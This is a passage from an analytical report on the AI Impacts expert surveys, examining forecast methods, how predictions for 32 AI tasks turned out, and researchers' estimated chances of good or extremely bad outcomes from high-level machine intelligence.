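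Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. In the 2025 paper, they point to the HLMI question's no-disruption condition and the series of particular jobs before the FAOL question as possible causes. In their 2024 preprint, they suggested two more, based on their experience of testing the questions. People may think of physical work when they read about jobs but not when they read about tasks, or they may take "full automation" to mean that employers have adopted the machines. No edition of the survey tested these explanations directly, but the published answers allow some rough checks.

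Someone who expects a war or another catastrophe to halt research would give a later date for FAOL than for HLMI, because the HLMI question rules out such events. This effect is far too small to explain the gap between the two dates. In 2016 the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 10%. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event, and disruption would prevent it entirely, an even chance of disruption would lower that figure to about 5%. The median for FAOL was 0.01%, which would require respondents to be about 99.9% sure that science would break down within 20 years.

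The combined forecasts for 2022 are less extreme, but they lead to the same conclusion. They gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies very roughly 40% by 2050. They gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2050. To explain that gap, disruption would have to remove about three quarters of the chance of HLMI by 2050. The questions about truck drivers and salespeople, like the FAOL question, didn't rule out disruption, yet respondents still expected short waits before machines could do those jobs.

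In 2016, respondents expected truck drivers and surgeons to be automated well before AI researchers, who mostly work at a desk. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated (91 answers), followed by jobs in the sciences (77) and healthcare (56), which includes a good deal of hands-on work. These answers do not fit well with the idea that respondents considered physical work only when they read about jobs, because manual jobs should then have received the late dates.

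Respondents to the 2023 survey gave machines an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Adding physical work like this to the HLMI question would therefore not push the forecast back by decades.

In the job questions, AI Impacts twice reminded respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption. But "full automation of labor" (FAOL) sounds like a description of a whole economy. In the fixed-years version, AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that FAOL "will happen", while the HLMI question concerned whether HLMI "exists". Some respondents may well have thought about adoption despite the instructions.

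Time for adoption could explain part of the gap, but probably not a century. If respondents were adding time for adoption, they should have added it for truck drivers too, and the median estimate for an even chance of automating that job was 10 years. This comparison isn't decisive, because respondents might expect haulage firms to buy driverless trucks quickly and hospitals to replace surgeons slowly.

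Just before the FAOL question, respondents were asked to name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. In 2016, the median answer was 100 years for that job and 90 years for all jobs. All jobs can't be automated before one of them is, so some respondents were careless. But the two medians are so close that many people probably based their answer about all jobs on the job they had just named.

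The people who received the HLMI question had no such prompt. "Every task" also includes the hardest task, but people can easily picture ordinary ones when they read it. This explanation fits the published numbers better than the other three. It can also account for the gap in near-term forecasts, since one very hard job is enough to rule out full automation within 20 years. AI Impacts could test it by asking some people for a FAOL date without the job questions, and asking others to name the hardest task they can think of before they give an HLMI date.

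How respondents interpret "task" may add to the effect. A respondent who thinks of tasks as small, separate pieces of work might expect machines to draft every contract and look up every precedent long before they can replace a lawyer. For that person, HLMI and FAOL are different events, so it is consistent to give them different dates.

It is hard to tell which of the two dates is closer to what researchers actually believe. The FAOL date deserves more weight if naming a hard job makes people think more carefully, but the HLMI date does if it makes them fixate on one difficult example and forget how much AI might change in 50 years.

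### Other ways of combining the answers

Adamczewski's reanalysis covers only the 2023 data, but the 2022 forecasts come from essentially the same method. The reanalysis examined both main steps of that method, curve fitting and averaging.

The curve fitting looks unreliable for individual respondents. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. When it can't fit all three, least squares tends to match two and miss the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which reduces the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. Adamczewski judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor.

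Adamczewski tried other families of curves, a different measure of closeness of fit, and flexible curves that pass through all three points exactly. None of these changed the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable. The poor fits are therefore a reason to distrust some of the individual curves in the published charts, but not the headline years.

The choice of averaging method matters more. One can take the median probability for each year instead of the mean. Suppose a third person joins the worked example, also with an average wait of 150 years. The mean of the three probabilities reaches 50% after about 51 years. The median equals the probability shared by the two people who agree, so it reaches 50% after 104 years.

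In the real data, the two methods give very similar 50% years for both HLMI and FAOL, but the median gives lower probabilities for the near future and higher ones for the distant future, so it makes the group look more certain. The difference is greatest for FAOL because respondents are split. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster gives probabilities near zero and another gives probabilities near 100%, so a mean of around 50% describes very few of them. This split also explains why, under the original method, the 2023 forecast for FAOL does not reach 80% until 2843.

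Adamczewski preferred the median but had very low confidence that it was an improvement, and called the mean a reasonable option. A third option, the geometric mean of odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, changing the 1% to 0.1% lowers the ordinary mean only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but lowers the geometric mean of odds from about 3.2% to 1.0%. However, the geometric mean of odds doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

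Adamczewski's most consequential change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and weight them equally. For the 2023 survey, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 50% year is 26 years later than the 2047 that Grace and colleagues report for HLMI. Nearly all of that shift must come from including the FAOL answers, since the median and the flexible curves barely affect the 50% year.

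Whether to combine the answers to the two questions depends on why they differ. Leaving one out discards half of the evidence if both questions describe the same event, but if respondents understood them as different events, the combined date of 2073 forecasts neither. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence in combining them. Doing so also hides wide disagreement, since the middle half of respondents gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048.

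The argument for a combined figure rests partly on how people cite the results. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This small sample suggests that readers mostly saw the earlier HLMI date, even when the paper presented the two side by side.

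## When AI could do 32 specific tasks

The forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks are the survey's only direct evidence of how well machine learning researchers predict progress in their own field. AI has already done some of the tasks, and the expected dates for others have passed, but nobody can yet check the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL).

The tasks come from translation, image recognition, mathematics, computer games, robotics, writing and music. One is to "fold laundry as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Another is to "play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker". A third is to write a high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors".

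### What counted as feasible

AI Impacts asked when each task would be feasible. A task counted as feasible if a lab with the best resources would need less than a year to get AI to do it, whether or not any lab wanted to.

This is a loose test, because a task can be feasible before anyone demonstrates it. If a lab builds a system in ten months and shows it in November, the task was already feasible in January. A task that no large lab cares about could be feasible for years without anyone demonstrating it. Angry Birds, a game in which the player knocks down towers of blocks with a catapult, may be an example. Respondents in both surveys expected AI to beat the best human players within a few years. If AI has not done so, that is little evidence that the task is infeasible unless a leading lab has tried.

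A grader can therefore be sure that a task is feasible once AI has done it, but a task AI hasn't done may also be feasible.

### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander compared both sets of forecasts with what AI had achieved by then, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk. The table shows ten of the 32 tasks. Each date is the one by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do the task. The last column shows Alexander's grading, for which he drew on three judges.

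| Task | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Achieved, as judged in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Fold laundry | mid-2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
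| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Not yet |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | Not yet |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 2046 | 2032 | Not yet |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Not yet |

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 column. The respondents got poker and the history essay exactly right. By Alexander's count, their forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six, which suggests no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. Angry Birds was the only task that AI failed to do by the date when they were 90% sure it would.

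The count of six late tasks doesn't match the dates Alexander printed. Six tasks did come early, but by those dates eight were late. AI had achieved three of the eight slightly behind schedule and had not yet achieved the other five: telephone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. Six early and eight late is still fairly balanced, so the correction doesn't weaken the argument much.

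Levermore (2023) had graded the same 2016 forecasts a few months earlier in a post on AI Impacts' website, and reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Levermore judged that AI had publicly done ten of the 32 tasks by February 2023, with a plausible range of seven to 15. The respondents' probabilities implied about nine. To allow for the one-year test of feasibility, Levermore compared what AI had done after 6.5 years with what respondents had expected to be feasible after 5.5.

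Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had multiplied all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 (about 0.27) or divided them by 1.5 (0.29). When Levermore randomly shuffled the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31, so the respondents seem to have had some idea of which tasks were easier.

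But 0.21 is not a very good score. A forecaster who gave every task a 31% chance, the share that AI had mastered (ten of 32), would also have scored 0.21. Nobody could have known that share in advance, and Levermore's method was somewhat harsh, since a respondent who gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten counted as having given only 10% at 5.5 years. Even so, the 2016 respondents were good at predicting how many tasks AI would master but much less so at predicting which ones.

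### Why the 2022 forecasts looked so much worse

When Alexander graded the 2022 forecasts in the same way, nine events had come earlier than expected and none had come on time or late. Eight of the nine happened before the date by which the median respondent gave them a 10% chance of happening. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside a 90% confidence interval, but the range from a 10% to a 90% chance is an 80% interval.

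The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so any task AI had achieved by 2023 had to count as early, and none could yet be late. The count of nine early and none late is therefore less damning than it sounds. The number of early tasks matters more. If the respondents had been well calibrated, only about one task in ten, or three of the 32, should have arrived before its 10% date. Eight had done so within a year of the survey.

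AI had achieved three of the nine tasks before the survey began. In 2019, Pluribus beat professional poker players, including a former World Series of Poker champion, and all three of Alexander's judges agreed that this was enough to complete the task. Respondents in 2022 still predicted that the poker task was five years away. They predicted 2025 for writing simple Python code and for sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, but Alexander says AI achieved both in 2021.

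One defence of the respondents is that these were trick questions. Each respondent saw only some of the 32 tasks. Someone who saw a task that AI had already done, alongside others that looked unsolved, may have assumed the description meant something harder. A few people answered zero years, but others may have doubted themselves. The outdated background notes under some tasks probably added to the confusion.

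Alexander tests this defence with five tasks that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than four months after the survey closed. No AI had publicly done these tasks when respondents saw them, so respondents had no reason to suspect a trick.

| Task credited to ChatGPT | Median wait expected in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any seen in training | 5 years |
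| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 4–5 years |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than such an expert | 5 years |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 10 years |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 9 years |

These waits are about as long as the ones respondents gave for other hard problems. Under the survey's definition, respondents had to judge when the best labs could do a task within a year. A leading lab was within months of doing all five, so the right answer was arguably zero. They could hardly have known what OpenAI was about to release, but if the judges graded fairly, respondents badly misjudged what the best labs could do.

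Respondents were little better at predicting the order in which AI would become able to do the tasks than at predicting when. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between how soon they expected AI to do a task and whether it had done so. In 2022, respondents again expected Angry Birds to be the first task AI could do.

### A distance instead of a date

Both surveys put the same questions to researchers from the same conferences, so it is odd that the 2016 group did so well and the 2022 group so badly. Alexander suggests that both groups chose time spans that sounded sensible instead of really forecasting dates. They may have chosen a few years for something that seemed nearly solved, ten for something harder, and 50 for something very hard. According to a joke known as Platt's law, human-level AI is always about 30 years away.

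If so, the 2016 respondents were lucky. Suppose people always say a certain task is seven years away. Those asked in 2016 would predict 2023, and those asked in 2022 would predict 2029. If AI did the task in 2023, the first prediction would be correct and the second six years too late, even though both groups said seven years.

The surveys were six years apart, so if respondents placed each task the same number of years away both times, its date should have moved six years later. If they had a fixed date in mind and learned nothing new, it shouldn't have moved at all. The median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The average movement was only about one year, but three tasks account for much of the difference between the median and the average. The dates for publishable theorems, the Putnam competition and a best-selling novel moved earlier by 29, 24 and 14 years.

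Alexander's figures also show that respondents favored round numbers. The median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. This looks more like a rough sense of how far off the tasks were than careful reasoning about each one. But the figures also count against the simplest version of the argument, because the typical wait halved. For eight tasks, including building any Lego set and imitating a Taylor Swift song, the median fell from ten years to five. The predicted date for those tasks moved by only one year because the 2022 respondents had accounted for the time that had passed.

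A forecast date can also move later for good reasons, though the one for poker did not. In 2016 the median respondent expected robots to fold laundry within five and a half years. When that time had passed without success, a sensible forecaster would conclude that the problem was harder than it had looked and choose a later date.

Only 45 of the 2022 respondents, or about 6%, had also answered in 2016, so the two surveys mostly sampled different people. Each task also had only 24 to 52 answers in 2016, so a median could easily have moved by a year or two by chance.

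Grace and colleagues report that the average date for the 32 tasks moved a year earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The surveys were about 14 months apart, so the dates would have moved a little over a year later if the expected waits had stayed the same. The average wait therefore shrank by about two years. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and respondents evidently reacted to it.

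Among researchers who answered in years, the expected wait fell by a statistically significant amount for seven tasks. The largest fall was about six years, for writing a best-selling novel, followed by five years for answering questions with no settled answer. The wait for poker fell by about one year, which could be chance. So researchers do revise their estimates after spectacular advances, but most apparently did not do so after a system beat poker champions in 2019.

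### How much depends on the grading

All of this rests on decisions about what AI had done by 2023, and many of these were close calls.

Alexander's tables are inconsistent about two tasks. When grading the 2016 forecasts, Alexander counted speech transcription as achieved in 2022 and reconstructing a 3D scene from a short video as achieved in 2021. The tables for the 2022 forecasts list both as not yet achieved. If the first version is right, the 2022 forecasts were too late for 11 tasks instead of nine. If the second is right, only four tasks were achieved earlier than the 2016 respondents forecast and eight were late, so those respondents would start to look too optimistic. Levermore judged both tasks achieved, which favours the first version.

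The two graders disagreed about the essay task. Alexander dates its achievement to 2023 and treats it as the best example of the 2016 respondents' foresight, but Levermore marked it as not achieved by February of that year. Levermore's post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, was also copied to the forum LessWrong. In the discussion there, an essay by GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, was rated "a 5 - maybe a 6", which falls short of a high grade. Levermore replied that GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably did meet the standard.

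A stricter reader could reject several of the tasks credited to ChatGPT, because the full descriptions, which Grace and colleagues reprint, are more demanding than the short labels. To pass the two tasks on easily googled questions, AI has to find the answers on the internet and answer any such question better than an expert who also has internet access. ChatGPT couldn't search the web when it came out, and it often made things up. For the game task, AI has to explain the moves in any computer game that machines play well. For the sorting task, it has to learn to sort without being given the form of the solution, but ChatGPT was trained on a large part of the internet, which includes many explanations of how to sort a list.

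If ChatGPT fails those four, the number of events that came earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted falls from nine to five. Their record would then look better, though still not good. Chatbots with web search followed within months, so the objection about searching would barely change the dates. The objection also doesn't apply to poker or image classification, where AI had succeeded before the survey began.

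Some of Alexander's labels err in the other direction. The essay describes the laundry task as folding "as well as the best humans", but AI Impacts asked only for the speed and quality of a median shop employee. The StarCraft label leaves out a condition that makes the task harder, which is that the machine must play from a video of the screen. It isn't clear from the essay whether the judges worked from the labels or the full descriptions.

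### Medians and averaged curves

Alexander compares median dates, and all but one of the 2016 medians match those Levermore took from people who answered in years. For their main published results, the surveyors instead combined answers given in years with answers given as probabilities, averaging the curves fitted to each person's answers, as they did for HLMI. People who gave probabilities often forecast later dates. In 2016, the median respondent who answered in years saw an even chance of a Top 40 song within ten years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put that chance at 27.5%. Among the ten tasks Levermore checked, people who gave probabilities made later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier ones for two.

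For some tasks the choice of method changes the date a good deal.

| Task, 2016 survey | Median wait | Wait from averaged curves |
|---|---|---|
| High-school history essay | 7 years | 9.6 years |
| Factual questions | 5 years | 7.2 years |
| Telephone banking | 6 years | 8.2 years |
| Go, with no more practice games than a human | 8.5 years | 17.6 years |
| Publishable theorems | 50 years | 43.4 years |

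The most telling case is the history essay, for which the median prediction in 2016 was 2023, the year in which Alexander judged that AI had achieved it. The surveyors' own method gives 2026, the date Grace and colleagues put in the summary of their 2017 paper.

Grading the whole list against the averaged curves gives more early tasks than late ones, whereas Alexander found a balance. By Alexander's achievement dates, at least eight tasks came earlier than the 2016 respondents expected: the 3D scene, transcription, Python code, all three kinds of factual question, the essay and the explanation of game moves. Only StarCraft, Angry Birds and laundry were clearly overdue by 2023. Without the two tasks on which Alexander's tables disagree, there are still six early tasks and three overdue ones.

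On this reading, respondents made the same kinds of errors in 2016 and 2022. They underestimated AI's progress with language and code and overestimated its progress with some games and with robots, a pattern Levermore noticed even in the medians. The 2022 respondents had less time for their errors to cancel out. Alexander's argument about distances may still be right, but it no longer has to explain a sudden collapse in skill.

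The same regrading isn't possible for 2022 from the published paper, because Grace and colleagues show that year's averaged dates only as points on a chart. Anyone could calculate the dates from the anonymised answers, which are public.

### Fifteen tasks of 18, or 27 of 32

There are two counts of how the forecasts moved between the surveys. In Alexander's table, 27 of the 32 tasks have a later date in 2022 than in 2016, and five have an earlier one. Grace and colleagues write in the 2025 paper that "out of the 18 tasks asked in 2016", the forecasts for 15 moved later and three moved earlier.

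The surveyors asked about 32 tasks in 2016, not 18. The smaller number almost certainly comes from a chart in the 2017 paper, for which Grace and colleagues picked the 18 tasks that they could describe accurately with a short label. In Alexander's medians, 15 of these 18 tasks also moved later and three moved earlier (theorems, the Putnam competition and the best-selling novel). Of the 14 tasks that the chart left out, 12 moved later. The other two moved earlier, simple Python code by one year and translating a newly discovered language using a single bilingual text by four.

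The two counts agree where they overlap, even though one uses medians and the other uses averaged curves. The 2025 paper's figure is right about the direction of the change, but its wording could lead readers to think that 14 of the tasks were new in 2022. The minor edits to the task descriptions probably don't explain a shift in the same direction across so many unrelated tasks.

Of the 18 tasks, the three whose forecasts moved earlier were also the three that respondents had thought most distant in 2016, while forecasts for tasks that had seemed close moved later. Uneven progress in AI could explain this pattern, since language models had improved greatly and household robots had not. But the pattern would also appear if respondents in 2022 were only less willing to predict very short or very long waits.

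### Mathematics since 2023

The two mathematical tasks had the longest forecasts of all in 2016, and they are the tasks on which AI has since most clearly progressed faster than forecast. The first sign came in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Grace and colleagues mention this result as a correction to a report from three months earlier, which had described AI as behind people in competition mathematics.

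*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The surveyors had added a task of this kind in 2023, asking when AI could solve a long-standing open problem without further human input. Grace and colleagues' preprint gives the answer as 27 years, or about 2050, but it took less than three years. How independent the achievement was is somewhat disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

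Proving publishable theorems is a slightly different task. AI Impacts asked when AI could do this "routinely and autonomously", and the AI also has to come up with the theorems itself. One famous proof doesn't settle whether AI can do that routinely, but it makes the 2022 median of 2037 look far too late, and the 2016 median of 2066 even more so. The 2023 respondents didn't foresee the proof either, and put this task 22 years away. Those who answered in years gave almost exactly the same waits as in 2022, although ChatGPT had appeared in between.

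The Putnam competition is a contest for undergraduates, and its problems have known solutions. AI that can solve a Millennium Prize problem has very probably also met that standard, before the 2022 survey's median forecast of 2027 and about 25 years before the 2016 survey's.

Among the physical and musical tasks, the 2022 medians are 2027 for laundry, 2029 for a Top 40 song and 2032 for the 5 km race. These forecasts could already have proved too late, but it can't yet be known whether they were too early. More of the 2016 forecasts can be judged. Twelve of the 32, including the song, the race and the Lego set, had median dates between 2023 and 2026 and were still open when Alexander graded them. Those dates have now passed, so a grader could judge 28 of the 2016 forecasts, which would test the respondents much better than either of the 2023 gradings did.

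## How good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity

On average, respondents in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of good outcomes and a 31% chance of bad ones. A much better-known result from the same question is that 48% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance.

### The question

As in 2016, respondents to the impact question had to assume that HLMI "will at some point exist". They then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The options ran from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad" in between. AI Impacts gave an example for each end of the scale: rapid growth in human flourishing for the best outcome and human extinction for the worst.

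Respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, even if they doubted that machines would ever be able to do every task, so their answers are not quite forecasts. If someone gave an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance under that assumption, and thought HLMI had an 80% chance of ever existing, their forecast of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI would be 8%. The question also had no deadline for HLMI or for the long run that follows it.

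Extinction is the more extreme of the two examples, because it is close to the worst possible outcome for humanity, while rapid growth in flourishing is some way short of the best. Respondents who took the examples literally would have put outcomes in the top category more readily than in the bottom one. AI Impacts gave everyone the same examples, so nobody can tell how much this affected the answers.

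### Medians and means

The 2022 figures and the 2016 means come from AI Impacts. The 2016 medians come from a 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues.

| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
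| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 9% | 14% |
| Total | 80% | 60% | 100% | 99% |

The 2022 means add up to less than 100% only because of rounding, but the medians do so because they miss the large probabilities that a minority of respondents puts on each outcome. Suppose five people each put 80% on a different outcome and 5% on each of the other four. Each outcome then gets one answer of 80% and four of 5%, so its median is 5% and its mean is 20%. The five medians add up to 25%, while the means add up to 100%.

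The medians added up to 80% in 2016 and 60% in 2022. This suggests that the 2022 respondents disagreed more, and that more of them put most of their probability on one or two outcomes.

For 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* gives medians of 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, in the same order. All but the last are close to the 2016 figures. If that survey's different definition of HLMI had little effect on the answers, the typical researcher became less hopeful about an extremely good outcome only after 2019.

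### More weight on good outcomes than on bad ones

The average respondent was optimistic in both years, but less so in 2022. The combined probability given to the two good outcomes fell from 57% to 50%, while that of the two bad ones rose from 23% to 31%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) describes the 31% as the weight researchers put on AI making the world "markedly worse". That wording is a little strong, since 17 of the 31 points went to "on balance bad", which could mean a modest net harm.

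Scoring the outcomes from +2 for extremely good to −2 for extremely bad gives an average of about +0.5 in 2016 and +0.3 in 2022, both between "more or less neutral" and "on balance good". But on this scale, extinction is only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance. Someone who considers extinction a hundred times worse could accept every number in the table and still think that building HLMI was a terrible gamble. AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether the risk was worth taking.

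The median probability given to an extremely good outcome halved, from 20% to 10%. Grace and colleagues cite this as a sign that researchers had become somewhat less optimistic. The mean fell less, from 27% to 24%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay the same for years and then jump when a few people in the middle change their answers.

The 2023 survey shows most clearly that the same person can be both hopeful and worried. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and 64% gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who were optimistic overall, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of those who were pessimistic overall gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

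Optimists who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance made up about 33% of all respondents (48% of 68%). Altogether, 58% of respondents gave it at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that group expected things to go well on balance.

### What the 48% means

About 268 of the 559 people who answered the impact question in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. About 140 people, or 25%, gave it a 0% chance. AI Impacts also reports that 9% gave it at least a 50% chance. The first three columns of the table follow from these published figures. The average answers in the fourth column are assumptions, chosen to show how answers spread this way can have a mean of 14%.

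| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of respondents | People | Assumed average answer | Points added to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 140 | 0% | 0 |
| Above 0% but below 10% | 27% | 151 | 4% | 1 |
| 10% or more but below 50% | 39% | 218 | 18% | 7 |
| 50% or more | 9% | 50 | 65% | 6 |
| Total | 100% | 559 | | 14 |

The median answer for the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, which is the answer of the 280th person when all 559 are ordered from least to most worried. The 48% who answered 10% or more begin at about the 292nd place. If about a dozen people had answered 10% instead of something lower, the median would have been 10%, and AI Impacts could have reported that the typical researcher saw a one in ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. The 5% median and the 48% share therefore describe almost the same point in the order, though they sound very different.

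The mean is much higher than the median because the 50 most worried respondents, only 9% of the group, account for about two fifths of the mean under the table's assumptions.

The margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the survey can't show whether slightly less or slightly more than half of similar researchers would have given at least 10%.

The 48% is the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It is neither the probability researchers assigned to such an outcome nor the share who expected one. Only about one respondent in 11 put the chance at 50% or more. The outcome also need not be extinction, which AI Impacts gave only as an example and asked about in separate questions.

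Another doubt is whether respondents chose small probabilities carefully. On the page for the 2016 survey, AI Impacts says the 5% median deserves attention but could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities". People who think an outcome is very unlikely but possible may write 5% even if they would not defend that figure against 1% or 0.1%. Having five boxes to fill may also encourage them to put a little in each. However, a quarter of respondents entered zero. The doubt also applies more to the 5% answers than to the larger ones that make up the 48%.

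### The change from 2016 to 2022

| Extremely bad outcome | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 355 | 559 | 2,704 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving at least 10% | Not reported | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving at least 50% | 3% | 9% | Not reported |

The 2016 count comes from Grace (2017), *AI hopes and fears in numbers*. It is slightly larger than the 352 reported in the published paper, possibly because the paper leaves out some people who did not finish.

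The median answer was the same in 2016 and 2022, but the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance tripled, from about 11 of 355 to about 50 of 559. This increase is too large to be explained by chance differences in who answered.

The growth of this small group probably explains most of the rise in the mean. Suppose its members gave 65% on average in both years. Everyone else must then have averaged about 7% in 2016 for the overall mean to be 9%. Moving another 6% of respondents from 7% to 65% raises the mean by about 3.5 of the total five points. The remaining 1.5 points come from everyone else, whose average must have risen from about 7% to 9%.

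The result depends on the assumed 65%. If the group averaged 50%, its growth explains about 2.5 of the five points, and if it averaged 80%, its growth explains about 4.4. The published percentages are also rounded, so the most worried respondents probably account for between half and nine tenths of the rise. The rest of the field also became somewhat more worried.

No 2016 figure has been published to compare with the 48%, so the 48% alone can't show that concern had grown. Because the 2016 median was 5%, the share giving at least 10% must have been below half. The 2023 survey had the same median and mean as the 2016 survey, and its share was 38%. If the answers were spread out similarly in both years, the 2016 share was also near 38% and rose by roughly ten points by 2022. This is only a rough guess, because very different spreads can produce the same median and mean. AI Impacts has published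 a chart with a column for every 2016 respondent, and counting the columns would give the actual share.

### The fall in 2023

In 2023, the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell ten points to 38%, and the mean probability returned to 9%. The ten-point fall is about twice what chance alone could easily produce in samples of these sizes. Grace and colleagues add in their 2024 preprint that one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance.

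The median stayed at 5% throughout. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, about 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The middle respondent was therefore well inside the second group, and no longer a dozen places from those who gave 10% or more.

Respondents gave the worst outcome less weight than before, which is surprising because ChatGPT had come out between the surveys, prominent researchers had signed public warnings about AI, and respondents now expected HLMI 13 years sooner. They also gave slightly less weight to an extremely good outcome, so part of the change was a move towards the middle rather than greater optimism. Answers to the questions that explicitly mention extinction hardly changed, which is another reason to doubt that researchers had become much less afraid.

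Some of the fall may come from the four venues added in 2023. Grace and colleagues say that authors from these venues had similar opinions to those from the original two conferences, but their published comparison covers only the dates for tasks, jobs and HLMI, not how good or bad the result would be.

Another possible cause of the fall is that people quit the 2022 survey early. Only 76% of respondents answered the impact question that year, compared with 97% in 2023. If all 179 people who didn't answer in 2022 would have given an extremely bad outcome less than 10%, the share giving it at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, and there would have been no fall. That assumption is extreme, because people who left before they saw the question had no obvious reason to be less worried than the rest, but a weaker version could account for a few of the ten points.

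Early quitting is a much poorer explanation for the rise between 2016 and 2022. Grace reports that about three quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached the impact question, almost exactly the same proportion as in 2022.

Payment probably doesn't explain the fall either. AI Impacts usually offered money in 2022 as well, and settled on $50 for the final round of invitations.

### The people who did not answer

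The 559 answers come from about 13% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2022. Grace wrote that nearly four times as many people had not answered the 2016 survey as had, and that their views were unknown. In 2022, the views of an even larger majority were unknown.

The surveyors have used public information to compare respondents with non-respondents. In 2016, non-respondents had spent longer in the field, an average of 11.1 years against 8.6 for respondents, and had more citations. In 2023, authors with at least 1,000 citations were again less likely to take part.

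The absence of senior researchers would matter if they viewed the risk differently, but in 2023 the differences were small. The table shows how many respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

| Respondents in 2023 | Gave at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 10 years in their current field | 51% |
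| At least 20 years in their current field | 48% |

Researchers with many years in their field were somewhat less worried, but highly cited researchers were not. More answers from senior people would therefore have lowered the figures only slightly, if at all. A more serious concern is that respondents and non-respondents of the same seniority may have held different opinions, which this check can't rule out.

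People strongly interested in the subject may also be more likely to respond. Only 10% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so the respondents were not mainly enthusiasts or campaigners.

It is unclear whether respondents who had thought a lot about AI risk were more worried, because Grace and colleagues give contradictory results for the impact question. In one table, 71% of these respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about AI risk. In another, the median was 5% in both groups. Both tables can't be right, since a group's median must be above 10% if 71% of its members answered above 10%. Until someone rechecks the data, neither table is a safe basis for saying how thinking about AI risk affects answers to this question.

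## The two new questions on human extinction

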